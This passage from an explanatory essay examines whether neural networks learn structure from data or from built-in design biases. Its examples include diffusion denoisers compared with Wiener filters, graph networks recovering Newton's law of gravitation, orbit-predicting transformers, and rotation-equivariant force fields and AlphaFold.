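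2. The best multiplier is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 for the sum and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the difference.
3. Converting back to pixels, the estimate of the first pixel is (0.9(u + v) + 0.5(u − v))/2 = 0.7u + 0.2v.

The neighbour gets a weight of 0.2 only because the two pixels are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the best estimate would be about 0.83u and the neighbour would get no weight. The neighbour's weight relative to the pixel's own also depends on the noise level. With a noise variance of 1.8, the estimate is 0.3u + 0.2v, so the neighbour counts two-thirds as much as the pixel itself. With a variance of 0.02, the estimate is about 0.95u + 0.04v. The neighbourhood thus shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli measured in trained networks, but here this follows from the data and the noise alone.

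For a full picture, the dataset's principal components replace the sum and difference. These components are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across the pictures. The Wiener filter measures how much of each pattern the noisy picture contains, multiplies that amount by S / (S + σ²), where S is the pattern's variance, and adds the patterns back together. The filter therefore shrinks the patterns with the highest variance least, and in varied photographs these are broad and smooth.

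The ring of four pixels used earlier for convolution shows where locality comes from. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposite pixels, and the noise variance is 0.25. The best linear estimate of a pixel's clean value then gives its own noisy value a weight of 0.725, each neighbour 0.1, and the opposite pixel −0.025. The opposite pixel gets almost no weight despite its correlation, because the neighbours already supply nearly all the information it could add.

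These weights are the same at every position, so the denoiser is a convolution, although nobody required it to be one. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robotics paper, proves that the best denoiser is a convolution whenever the data follow a Gaussian distribution whose statistics don't depend on position. The denoiser is also local if the strength of the detail falls off with its fineness according to a power law. An engineer who builds convolution into a network for such data is adding a structure the network would have learned from the data anyway.

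### Changing the pictures to change the network

Lukoianov and colleagues then checked whether trained networks behave like this filter. They measured how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes, which gives a map of which surrounding pixels the network uses. On CIFAR-10, the maps for a U-Net without self-attention looked much like those for a diffusion transformer, even though the transformer's self-attention isn't limited to nearby patches. Both sets of maps resembled the Wiener filter's, and all three sets shrank as the noise fell.

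On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred, uniformly scaled faces, the U-Net's maps had different shapes at different positions. The maps followed correlations between distant parts of the face, such as the two eyes. This agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's finding that equivariance made their predictions worse for a U-Net trained on faces.

The most direct test changed the data but not the architecture. Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net on the altered pictures. The colours averaged out to zero, so the average picture stayed the same, but all the pixels in the W now varied together. Once the noise was low enough, the network's map for a pixel contained the whole W, including parts far from that pixel.

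Even a barely visible pattern can have this effect, because many pixels share it. In the fainter version, the added colour varied between −0.1 and 0.1, so its variance at each pixel was about 0.0033. If the W covered 100 pixels, the variance of the whole pattern would be 100 times as large, about 0.33, but the noise along the pattern would be no stronger than at a single pixel. The Wiener filter would therefore keep the pattern even when the noise at each pixel was much stronger than the added colour.

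### Which formula comes closest

Lukoianov and colleagues also turned their account into a formula for generating pictures. They kept Kamb and Ganguli's weighted average of training pictures but replaced the measured square patches with the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives enough weight. They left out shifted copies, which hadn't improved the results. The table uses r² to compare each method's pictures with those of a trained U-Net, averaged over 128 samples. This version of r² is negative when the prediction is worse than a constant value.

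| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained best denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.303 | 0.831 | 0.402 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

Patches derived from the data did better than square patches on all three datasets. Kamb and Ganguli's formula is slightly ahead of the plain Wiener filter on CelebA-HQ, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the filter beats all the earlier formulas is slightly too strong. None of the formulas comes close to the second U-Net on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, so the networks share much behaviour that neither account explains.

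Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores far lower here than in their own tests, at 0.303 on CIFAR-10 against 0.90 for their U-Net. The two groups used different networks, numbers of steps and ways of averaging. Kamb and Ganguli also left out normalisation layers, which rescale a network's values, because these can carry information across the whole picture. Their high scores therefore come from networks built to stay close to the theory's assumptions, and the formula may fit more typical U-Nets less well.

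### A bias that suffices and a bias that is needed

Kamb and Ganguli show that imposing locality and equivariance, with the measured patch sizes, is enough to explain most of the images that small convolutional generators produce. They don't show that convolution is necessary, and the diffusion transformer suggests it isn't, because it has similar maps without the convolutional design. The W experiment shows that a U-Net's convolution doesn't guarantee locality, because the network stopped being local when non-local dependence suited the training pictures better.

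Both groups can be largely right because, for varied photographs, the locality built into convolution roughly matches what a network would learn from the pixel correlations. A test on those photographs therefore can't distinguish a built-in pattern from a learned one. Tests with aligned faces and the added W can, because the built-in pattern differs from the one in the data. In both cases the U-Net learned the pattern in the data, as far as its architecture allowed. A network whose layers reach only 17 pixels could not have directly linked pixels farther apart.

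But the data can't be the whole explanation. An unconstrained learner that fitted the training pictures perfectly would only copy them, so some bias must prevent this. In the Wiener filter, that bias is linearity, a severe restriction. It is less clear what prevents copying in a transformer. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) reports a local bias shared by a variety of architectures. This bias could come from their common training data, their common training method or both.

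Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, put the rival formulas into one framework and fitted the size and shape of the patches directly to a trained network. They started from Lukoianov and colleagues' hard-edged patches, but the fitted weights faded gradually with distance and looked more like the original Wiener filter. They also cite evidence that separate diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, even when the models have different architectures or were trained on different halves of a dataset. This would be surprising if each design's own biases determined the result.

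The circularity objection therefore doesn't automatically disqualify what a network with a built-in bias appears to have learned. If a network without the bias learns the same thing from the same pictures, that is evidence that the structure comes from the pictures. It may still not come from the world. People had centred and scaled the faces in CelebA-HQ, and the W existed only because researchers drew it.

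### When attention-based generators need distant context

Locality in image generators concerns pixels and textures, which differ from human concepts such as "zebra". Work from 2026 suggests that local denoising fails at about the point where the kind of thing a picture shows is determined.

In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a picture into a patch A, a ring B around it, and the rest, C. They ask how much C reveals about A to someone who already knows B, a quantity called conditional mutual information. If it is zero, a denoiser restoring A loses nothing by ignoring C. In a picture of a zebra with little noise, the ring already shows stripes, so the distant parts add little. With overwhelming noise, no part of the picture is informative. In between, the ring may be too noisy to identify the animal even though the whole picture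 is still clear enough, and distant stripes then help to restore the patch.

That middle period is also when the generator commits to an animal. According to Liu and colleagues, another 2026 study found that the period in which distant context matters nearly coincides with the period of commitment in DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, both of which use self-attention. Liu and colleagues prove that the first period must fall within the second, provided that the picture's category explains a fixed share of the correlation between distant regions. When they tested the idea behind this assumption on Stable Diffusion 3, cutting off distant parts of the picture changed the model's predictions less, on average, if the model also had a description of the content. The assumption is plausible for animals, but it can fail for categories that depend on several regions together, such as the number of objects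 in a scene.

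## A graph network that recovers Newton's law of gravitation

Adding the letter W to photographs showed that training data can override an image generator's built-in tendencies. The data often has less influence in networks for physics, because their designers choose the inputs as well as the layers. But the designers' influence is also easier to measure in physics, because the human concept is a formula and each of its parts can be checked to see whether it came from the designers or the data.

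Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on the motions of the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where F is the size of the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

### From orbits to a formula

The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that gives the positions and velocities of bodies in the solar system. Lemos and colleagues used 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. They took a reading every 30 minutes from January 1980 to January 2013, trained on the first 30 years (about one orbit of Saturn) and kept the last three for validation. (These positions are not raw telescope sightings. NASA computes them from orbits fitted to observations, and the fitting already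 uses gravitational theory.)

Their network is a graph network in which each body is a point and a link joins every pair of bodies, which makes 465 links. Each body also has a scalar, a single number that training adjusts. The network predicts accelerations in five steps:

1. For each pair of bodies, it takes their two scalars and the displacement, which is the arrow from one body to the other.
2. A small fully connected network turns these into a second arrow, the interaction.
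3. One body receives this arrow and the other receives its exact opposite.
4. The network adds up the 30 arrows that each body receives.
5. It divides each body's total by that body's scalar, which gives the predicted acceleration.

Training adjusts the weights and the scalars together until the predictions match the recorded accelerations. The Sun's scalar is fixed at 1, so the other scalars are relative to it.

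On the validation years, the average squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, so a typical acceleration was off by about 4.5%. Orbits simulated with the network stayed close to the true ones for several months and then drifted away.

To get a formula, Lemos and colleagues isolated the small network from step 2 and used symbolic regression, which looks for short expressions that reproduce the network's output. Their program tested more than 100 million formulas and scored each one by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. A formula with the form of Newton's law scored highest.

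The scalars matched the bodies' true masses with an average error of about 9.1%. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the scalars, which cut the error to about 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits much better than the network had, and as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

### What the designers supplied

Lemos and colleagues built a lot of physics into the network and the formula search. The table lists each item and what it determines before training.

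| Supplied in advance | What it settles |
|---|---|
| One point per body | The solar system consists of separate bodies |
| Displacements as the only changing inputs | Forces don't depend on absolute position or on velocity |
| A sum over pairs | Forces act between two bodies at a time and add up |
| Opposite arrows within each pair | Forces are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) |
| One scalar per body, which divides the total | Acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law) |
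| Training data turned at random | No direction in space is special |
| Spherical coordinates, with logarithms of distance and force | A power of the distance becomes a straight line |
| Distance as an extra input to the search | The search doesn't have to construct it |
| Only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | The formula contains no sines, exponentials or roots |
| A preference for short formulas | A simple law beats a slightly more accurate complicated one |

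Lemos and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the rediscovery "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", in particular Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They add that the choice of coordinates and logarithmic units made learning easier.

Two of the less conspicuous items help a great deal. The first is the logarithms. Lemos and colleagues also store each scalar as a logarithm, and in these units Newton's law becomes

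log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is about the easiest function for a network to fit.

The second is the extra distance input. The search looked for one component of the force at a time, and the x component of Newton's law is

Fₓ = −G m₁ m₂ x / (r × r × r),

where x is the displacement along that axis. With r available, this takes seven quantities and six operations. Without it, the search would have to build r from the three components of the displacement, as the square root of x² + y² + z². The four arithmetic operators can't produce a square root, so the exact law would have been out of reach.

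Rotation symmetry is the only physical assumption that the network could have failed to learn. It was taught by randomly rotating the training data, and this kind of data augmentation does not guarantee that a network learns the symmetry. The rotations were needed because the planets move in nearly the same plane, and some did not complete an orbit during the training years. A network trained on the unrotated data could have learned a force that depends on direction.

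### What was left to find

These assumptions narrow the possible laws to a single unknown function. Let d be the displacement from one body to the other and F(d) the force. If no direction is special, the force must be equivariant to every rotation R:

F(Rd) = R F(d).

A rotation R about the line through the two bodies leaves the displacement d unchanged, so Rd = d and the equation becomes F(d) = R F(d). The force is therefore also unchanged by every such rotation, which is possible only if it points along the line.

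Suppose the displacement is (2, 0, 0) and the force is (5, 1, 0). A half-turn about the first axis leaves the displacement unchanged but turns the force into (5, −1, 0). The same displacement would then have two different forces, so the sideways part of the force has to be zero.

Some rotation connects any two displacements of the same length, so the size of the force can depend only on the distance and the two scalars. Call this size φ(m₁, m₂, r). Because the forces are equal and opposite, swapping the two bodies can't change it, provided the same rule applies whichever body comes first:

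φ(m₁, m₂, r) = φ(m₂, m₁, r).

So the designers fixed in advance the concepts of body, force and mass, the direction of the force, and its symmetry between the two bodies. The function φ had to be learned from the data, and it came out as G m₁ m₂ / r². This formula contains three findings: the inverse square, the product of the masses and the value of the constant.

The product is a real finding, since the sum m₁ + m₂ is symmetric too and would have satisfied every assumption. It also has a physical meaning. Dividing G m₁ m₂ / r² by m₁ gives an acceleration of G m₂ / r², in which the body's own mass has cancelled. The number that measures how strongly a body resists a force also measures how strongly gravity pulls on it, which is why heavy and light bodies fall alike. (The design made this easier to find by allowing each body only one number.)

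The cancellation explains most of the errors in the masses. A body's orbit contains no information about its own mass, so the network can learn the mass only from the body's effect on others. Lemos and colleagues found the largest errors for bodies with little gravitational influence, such as Venus and Mercury, which have no moons.

The inverse square could also have come out differently. In an earlier version of the method, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, trained similar networks on simulated worlds, some with gravity that falls off as 1/r² and others with gravity that falls off as 1/r. In a two-dimensional world of the second kind, the formula search returned

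(0.46 m₂ Δy − 1.55 m₂ Δx) / r²,

where Δx and Δy are the components of the displacement. This looks like an inverse square but isn't one. The true force there has components m₂ Δx / r² and m₂ Δy / r², because the extra r in the denominator turns the displacement into an arrow of length 1. The formula is a mixture of those two components, so the search had found the 1/r law.

A network of this type recovers the law that generated its data. The circularity objection is very strong for the concept of force, which Lemos and colleagues' network was almost certain to contain, but weak for the exponent.

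### When the messages between bodies are forces

Lemos and colleagues fixed the rule that turns interactions into accelerations. In the earlier networks, that rule was a second small network that training could shape freely, so the vectors passed between bodies, known as messages, did not have to be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues made them so by limiting their length. A force in two dimensions has two components, so in the two-dimensional worlds they allowed two numbers per message. Let g be the rule that turns the summed messages into a net force. If it works for any number of bodies, then for messages a and b from two bodies,

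g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b),

since the two forces must add up. A rule with this property is linear, so each message has to be a linear transformation of the true force. The trained networks' messages behaved this way.

The argument may not hold for longer messages, because each sender could put its position and mass in separate slots of the message and the receiver could then compute all the forces. This may work for the six bodies in the training data but fail when a seventh is added. Consistent with this, Cranmer and colleagues found that networks with longer messages became much less accurate when the system had more bodies.

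Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tested how much of this constraint is necessary. One network could use 100 numbers per message. A second could use only one per spatial dimension. A third could use 100 but was penalized for large values, which encouraged it to use only a few of the numbers. The researchers measured how well linear combinations of the true force components reproduced the two or three message components that varied most. In the table, 1 is a perfect match.

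| Simulated force | 100 numbers | 2 or 3 numbers | 100 numbers with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r² gravity, two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 1/r² gravity, three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

The first column shows that representing each body as a point and summing the messages isn't enough to make the messages into forces. The unconstrained network may still have contained information about forces despite its low scores, because that information could have been mixed with other things or spread over many components.

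The penalty is a weaker assumption than a fixed length, since it doesn't give the network the number of dimensions. It was enough for gravity and springs, which suggests that force is a fairly natural way to summarise those systems. It failed for electric charges, although the paper's text describes the messages of all the constrained networks as highly correlated with the true forces.

### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

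A transformer has no built-in points for bodies, sum over pairs or division by mass. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the positions of the Sun and planets into a sequence of tokens, and trained the transformer to predict the next ones. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an r² above 0.9999.

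Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer had come to rely on Newtonian mechanics. They trained it further on a small number of true forces and examined the forces it predicted elsewhere. A model that already represents the solar system in terms of masses, distances and velocities should need few examples, because force is a simple function of these.

After training on 1% of the force vectors in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, symbolic regression on its predictions returned a different formula for each of five samples. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

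The failure did not come from the formula search. Vafa and colleagues gave the same task to a very simple method, which predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. Its inputs were the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This method has no concept of force beyond the examples it receives, so its success came almost entirely from having the right inputs and labels.

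A possible objection to the test is that the transformer could not have learned a planet's mass from the orbits. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so a planet's mass barely affected any orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

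They ran a small version of the test on three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics. Later models may do better.

Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with that of Lemos and colleagues, whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in. The contrast fits the circularity objection, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the two networks also differed in their data, the form of their inputs and what they had to predict. Lemos and colleagues trained theirs directly on accelerations, and an acceleration is a force divided by a mass.

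The result also bears on Wentworth's reply that data swamps the prior. Training on twenty billion tokens made the transformer's predictions almost perfect, but it did not lead the transformer to represent the system the way Newton did. Wentworth's own distinction between what a system predicts and the structures it uses internally applies here.

### Ellipses or forces from the same orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three missing biases that explained the transformer's failure. Each is a much weaker assumption than Newton's laws.

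The first concerns the 7,000 bins. Each starts with a random list of numbers, so the transformer has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, as the pixel transformers had to learn which pixels are adjacent. In the trained transformer of Vafa and colleagues, a linear readout could recover a bin's position only roughly, with an r² of about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately, let alone their squares. Using fewer bins helped, and so did feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

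Ordinary numbers also let small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, so some simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew off. Adding noise to the training inputs taught the network to correct such errors. With this second change, the version with ordinary numbers beat the version with bins at every size of training set.

The network still didn't represent forces precisely. Its precision depended on the third change, which altered the number of past positions it could use. The table gives the approximate r² of linear readouts from the trained networks.

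| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

When given 100 positions, the network represented the orbit as an ellipse with a certain length, width and orientation, as Kepler did. It represented the force on the planet, as Newton did, when given two positions.

The reason for choosing two is that Newton's laws determine acceleration, which is the change in velocity. For a short time step,

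next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves from 0 to 3 along a line in one time step. At constant speed it would next reach 6. If it reaches only 5, the acceleration is −1. A network given only the first two positions can calculate where constant speed would take the planet, so the acceleration is nearly all it has left to work out. Every planet in this simulation orbited the same fixed Sun, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

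This makes the 0.999 less impressive than it looks. The acceleration is very nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear readout will find it in any layer that contains the two inputs and an accurate prediction of the next position, whether or not the network uses acceleration as a separate quantity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their readouts only find quantities the researchers already know to look for, and that their network doesn't output an equation. They also didn't give it the test that the earlier transformer failed.

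Liu and colleagues also used prior knowledge in their design, choosing two positions because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the current position and velocity determine what happens next. This is a far smaller hint than the ten items in Lemos and colleagues' design, and it would apply to any system with that property.

The ellipse and the force are both compact, accurate summaries of the same orbits, and a design choice determined which one the network used. This is the most informative result for the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it fits the "useful" version, which allows several workable abstractions, better than the "unique" version. The network given 100 positions predicted more accurately over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

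However, these simulations unusually favour the ellipse, because a single planet around a fixed Sun follows an exact ellipse forever. A learner that knows the ellipse gains nothing from also learning the force. Forces are more useful in the real solar system, where moons orbit moving planets and the planets disturb one another. Richer data might lead more learners to Newton's law, though none of these experiments tested that on a transformer.

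### Physical variables found in video

All of these networks received coordinates of bodies that someone had already picked out. The vast majority of methods for discovering equations also rely on variables known beforehand, such as the position and velocity of an object, according to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023). Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, attributes the choice of variables to "convenience and intuition".

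Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video instead. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames, and tried to find how many variables are needed to describe each one. A single pendulum needs two, usually its angle and how fast the angle changes. A double pendulum, with one arm hanging from another, needs four. If the arm can also stretch, it needs six.

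The method has three stages:

1. A convolutional network compresses two successive frames into a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next two frames. The list is much longer than necessary.
2. An algorithm estimates how many independent variables the lists contain, by counting how the number of neighbouring lists grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a surface. With four variables, the number grows 16-fold.
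3. A second network compresses each list to exactly that many numbers, which become the system's variables.

The estimates matched the expected two, four and six, but only after a rounding rule that used a little human knowledge of physics. Columbia Engineering, the researchers' own faculty, reports that the program's answer for a double pendulum was 4.7, which is closer to 5 than to the correct 4. Chen and colleagues got 4 by rounding to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. A later method, in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), rounds to the nearest whole number and also requires the variables to change smoothly.

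The program's variables were not the ones people use. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues trained another small network to convert the program's variables into human ones, using the correct answers for 30% of the data. For the single pendulum, it recovered the angle to within about 6 degrees on average. For the double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees for each arm. The program's variables therefore encoded the angles, but recovering them took a trained, nonlinear conversion.

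The program was partly constrained, because its network was convolutional and researchers had chosen and framed the system in each video. Even so, it received no angles, masses or velocities, so its agreement on the number of variables is more significant than the same agreement from a network that received them. The number is also a property of the system, because every complete set of variables without redundancy has the same size. Many different sets have that size, and nothing in the data favored the angles that a physicist would choose.

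## Models of molecules and proteins with and without rotation symmetry

In the solar-system experiment, Lemos and colleagues taught their network rotation symmetry by randomly rotating the training data. Some designers of networks for chemistry do the same, while others build the symmetry into the layers. Both kinds of network predict the same quantities, so chemistry allows a fairly direct comparison between learned and built-in symmetry.

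### Energies stay the same and forces turn

A neural force field is a network that takes the element and position of each atom in a molecule or crystal and predicts the energy of the whole arrangement and the force on each atom. Engineers train it on results from density functional theory, a slow quantum-mechanical calculation that the network then replaces.

If someone turns a molecule in empty space, its energy stays the same and its forces turn with it. With X for the positions of the atoms and R for any rotation,

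E(RX) = E(X) and F(RX) = R F(X).

The energy is invariant under rotation and the forces are equivariant. The equivariance follows from the invariance, because the force on an atom points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest, and this direction turns with the molecule. A "conservative" model predicts only the energy and calculates the forces from the energy's slope. A "direct" model predicts the forces as separate outputs, which takes less computation but doesn't guarantee that forces and energy agree. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, note that engineers can train a direct model first and convert it to a conservative one later.

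### A layer that keeps scalars and vectors apart

An equivariant layer stores scalars and vectors for each atom. Scalars, such as a code for the element, don't change when the molecule rotates. Vectors are arrows that rotate with the molecule. The layer may add vectors, multiply them by scalars, and compute new scalars from the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

For example, put atom A at the origin, atom B at (1, 0, 0) and atom C at (0, 2, 0). A small network converts each distance into a weight, say 3 for a distance of 1 and 1 for a distance of 2. Atom A's new vector is the weighted sum of the arrows to its neighbours:

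3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 0).

A quarter-turn anticlockwise about the third axis moves B to (0, 1, 0) and C to (−2, 0, 0). The distances don't change, so the weights don't either, and the new vector is (−2, 3, 0), which is the old vector after the same quarter-turn. Its squared length is 13 before and after the turn, so later layers can use it as a scalar.

The usual nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero, would break the rotation symmetry if the layer applied it to the components of vectors. It would leave (3, 2, 0) unchanged but change (−2, 3, 0), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 3, 0), which is not a rotated copy of (3, 2, 0). Equivariant networks therefore apply such steps only to scalars.

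Vectors also lose some information. If atom A has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, the arrows pointing to them cancel, and the sum is zero whichever axis the neighbours lie on. Summing the squares of the first two components gives (2, 0) for neighbours one unit away along the first axis and (0, 2) for neighbours one unit away along the second. Such quantities also change predictably when the molecule rotates. Networks that carry them, called higher-order networks, can represent finer directional patterns but need more computation.

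### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, from the company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a final stage, the structure module, that respects rotation exactly. Each amino acid has its own position and its own set of axes, and the module updates them as follows:

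1. Each amino acid generates several points, located relative to its own axes.
2. The module places all the points in one shared space and measures the squared distances between those of different amino acids.
3. These distances help determine how much information each amino acid takes from each of the others.
4. Each amino acid moves and turns by an amount expressed in its own axes.

Distances don't change when the whole protein turns, so the third step is invariant. The fourth is equivariant because a move of one unit "forward" along an amino acid's own axis turns with the amino acid.

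Jumper and colleagues credit a "physical and geometric inductive bias" with helping AlphaFold 2 learn efficiently from a limited number of known structures. In a blind contest in 2020, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

AlphaFold 3 no longer guarantees rotation symmetry. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model that removes noise from raw atom coordinates. The diffusion model has no axes for each amino acid and no equivariant layers, and they randomly rotated and shifted the coordinates during training. They had found that removing most of the structure module's complexity made AlphaFold 2 only slightly less accurate. The axes were also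 awkward for the drugs, ions and other molecules that the new system had to handle.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, on both single proteins and complexes. Built-in rotation symmetry is therefore not necessary for the best accuracy on this task. But the comparison can't show how dropping the symmetry affected accuracy, because Abramson and colleagues also simplified the processing of related sequences, replaced the network's main building block and changed the training method. They also added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data.

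Protein structure prediction is also an easy test of rotation symmetry. A sequence has no orientation, so every orientation of the predicted structure is equally correct, and the scoring methods either compare distances or first align the prediction with the true structure. With a force field, however, a predicted force that points the wrong way is an error.

In one benchmark, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere, like a left glove in place of a right one. Rotation can't turn one into the other, so a guarantee of rotation symmetry alone would not prevent this error, and the error isn't evidence that the network failed to learn rotations.

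### Two transformers on the same simulated collisions

Wentworth argues that enough data overwhelms a designer's prior. If so, the advantage of built-in symmetry should disappear with scale. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using simulated collisions rather than molecules. Each scene contained three to ten rigid objects whose surfaces were made of small flat faces. The networks received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted them at a third.

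The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that had built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections, which they chose because its design was otherwise similar. Both networks were also built so that the order of the faces made no difference, half of the attention could pass only between faces of the same object, and the output step moved each object as a rigid whole. The comparison therefore isolates one symmetry fairly well but does not include a network without built-in structure.

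In both networks, the error fell with computation according to a power law:

error = F / C^γ,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. A larger exponent means a faster improvement. The exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The equivariant network's error was about half as large at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

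That factor overstates the practical advantage. Two networks with the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the software for equivariant layers used the hardware less efficiently.

The experiment on data had a different result. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of distinct training examples, so the networks saw each example more often. The standard transformer fell much further behind the equivariant network. Randomly rotating and shifting its examples let it catch up if training went through the data thousands of times. When it saw each example only once, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

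This only partly supports Wentworth. Both errors shrink towards zero, so the two networks' predictions converge. But the ratio between the errors hardly changed over a thousandfold increase in computation, and the gap in data efficiency closed only because people gave the second network information about the symmetry in another way.

### Scaling exponents for force fields

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger effect of architecture in force fields. They trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four designs pass messages between atoms, but only the last three in the table have rotation symmetry built in. The table gives exponents for computation, for the amount of data when data is the bottleneck, and for the number of weights when network size is the bottleneck.

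| Design | Geometric information it uses | Computation | Data | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw differences in position | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| EGNN | scalars and vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| eSEN | higher-order quantities | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

With 100 times as much computation, the unconstrained network's error would fall to about 52% of its earlier value and eSEN's to about 16%, so the gap grows with computation. The designs ranked in the same order when the researchers measured training time instead of operations.

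Augmentation did not close the gap either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without random rotations, it began to overfit and stopped following the power law. With them, it kept following the law, but the exponent was still about 0.14. They also added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, which made training take about six times as much computation and left the exponent for computation unchanged.

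They conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover symmetry for itself, but their results support a narrower claim. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect the same rotations, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent for EGNN, the simplest of the three, is only 0.031 above that of the unconstrained network. Letting eSEN carry higher-order quantities also improved its exponent without changing its symmetry. Much of the improvement must therefore come from richer geometric information rather than from the rotation guarantee.

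That could explain why the two studies disagree. The two transformers differed in little besides the symmetry and had about the same exponents, while the force fields differed in several ways and had very different exponents. The two studies also used very different tasks. Neither came near the scale of the largest language models, which use about a million times as much computation as the largest budget in the collision experiment.

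The third version of Orb, a family of force fields, has no built-in rotation symmetry, but its conservative models are among the most accurate at predicting energies in a comparison described below. These models train with an extra penalty, called equigrad, for changes in the predicted energy under small rotations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a similar penalty but could not get training to run stably, so their negative result covers only the simpler penalty on rotated copies. They also didn't test the preliminary training on noisy structures that an earlier Orb model used.

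### Fifty-nine models of matter

Two equally accurate networks may organise molecules differently. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of 59 models. Some take three-dimensional atom positions as input, some take text descriptions of molecules, and others take protein sequences or structures. A few are general language models.

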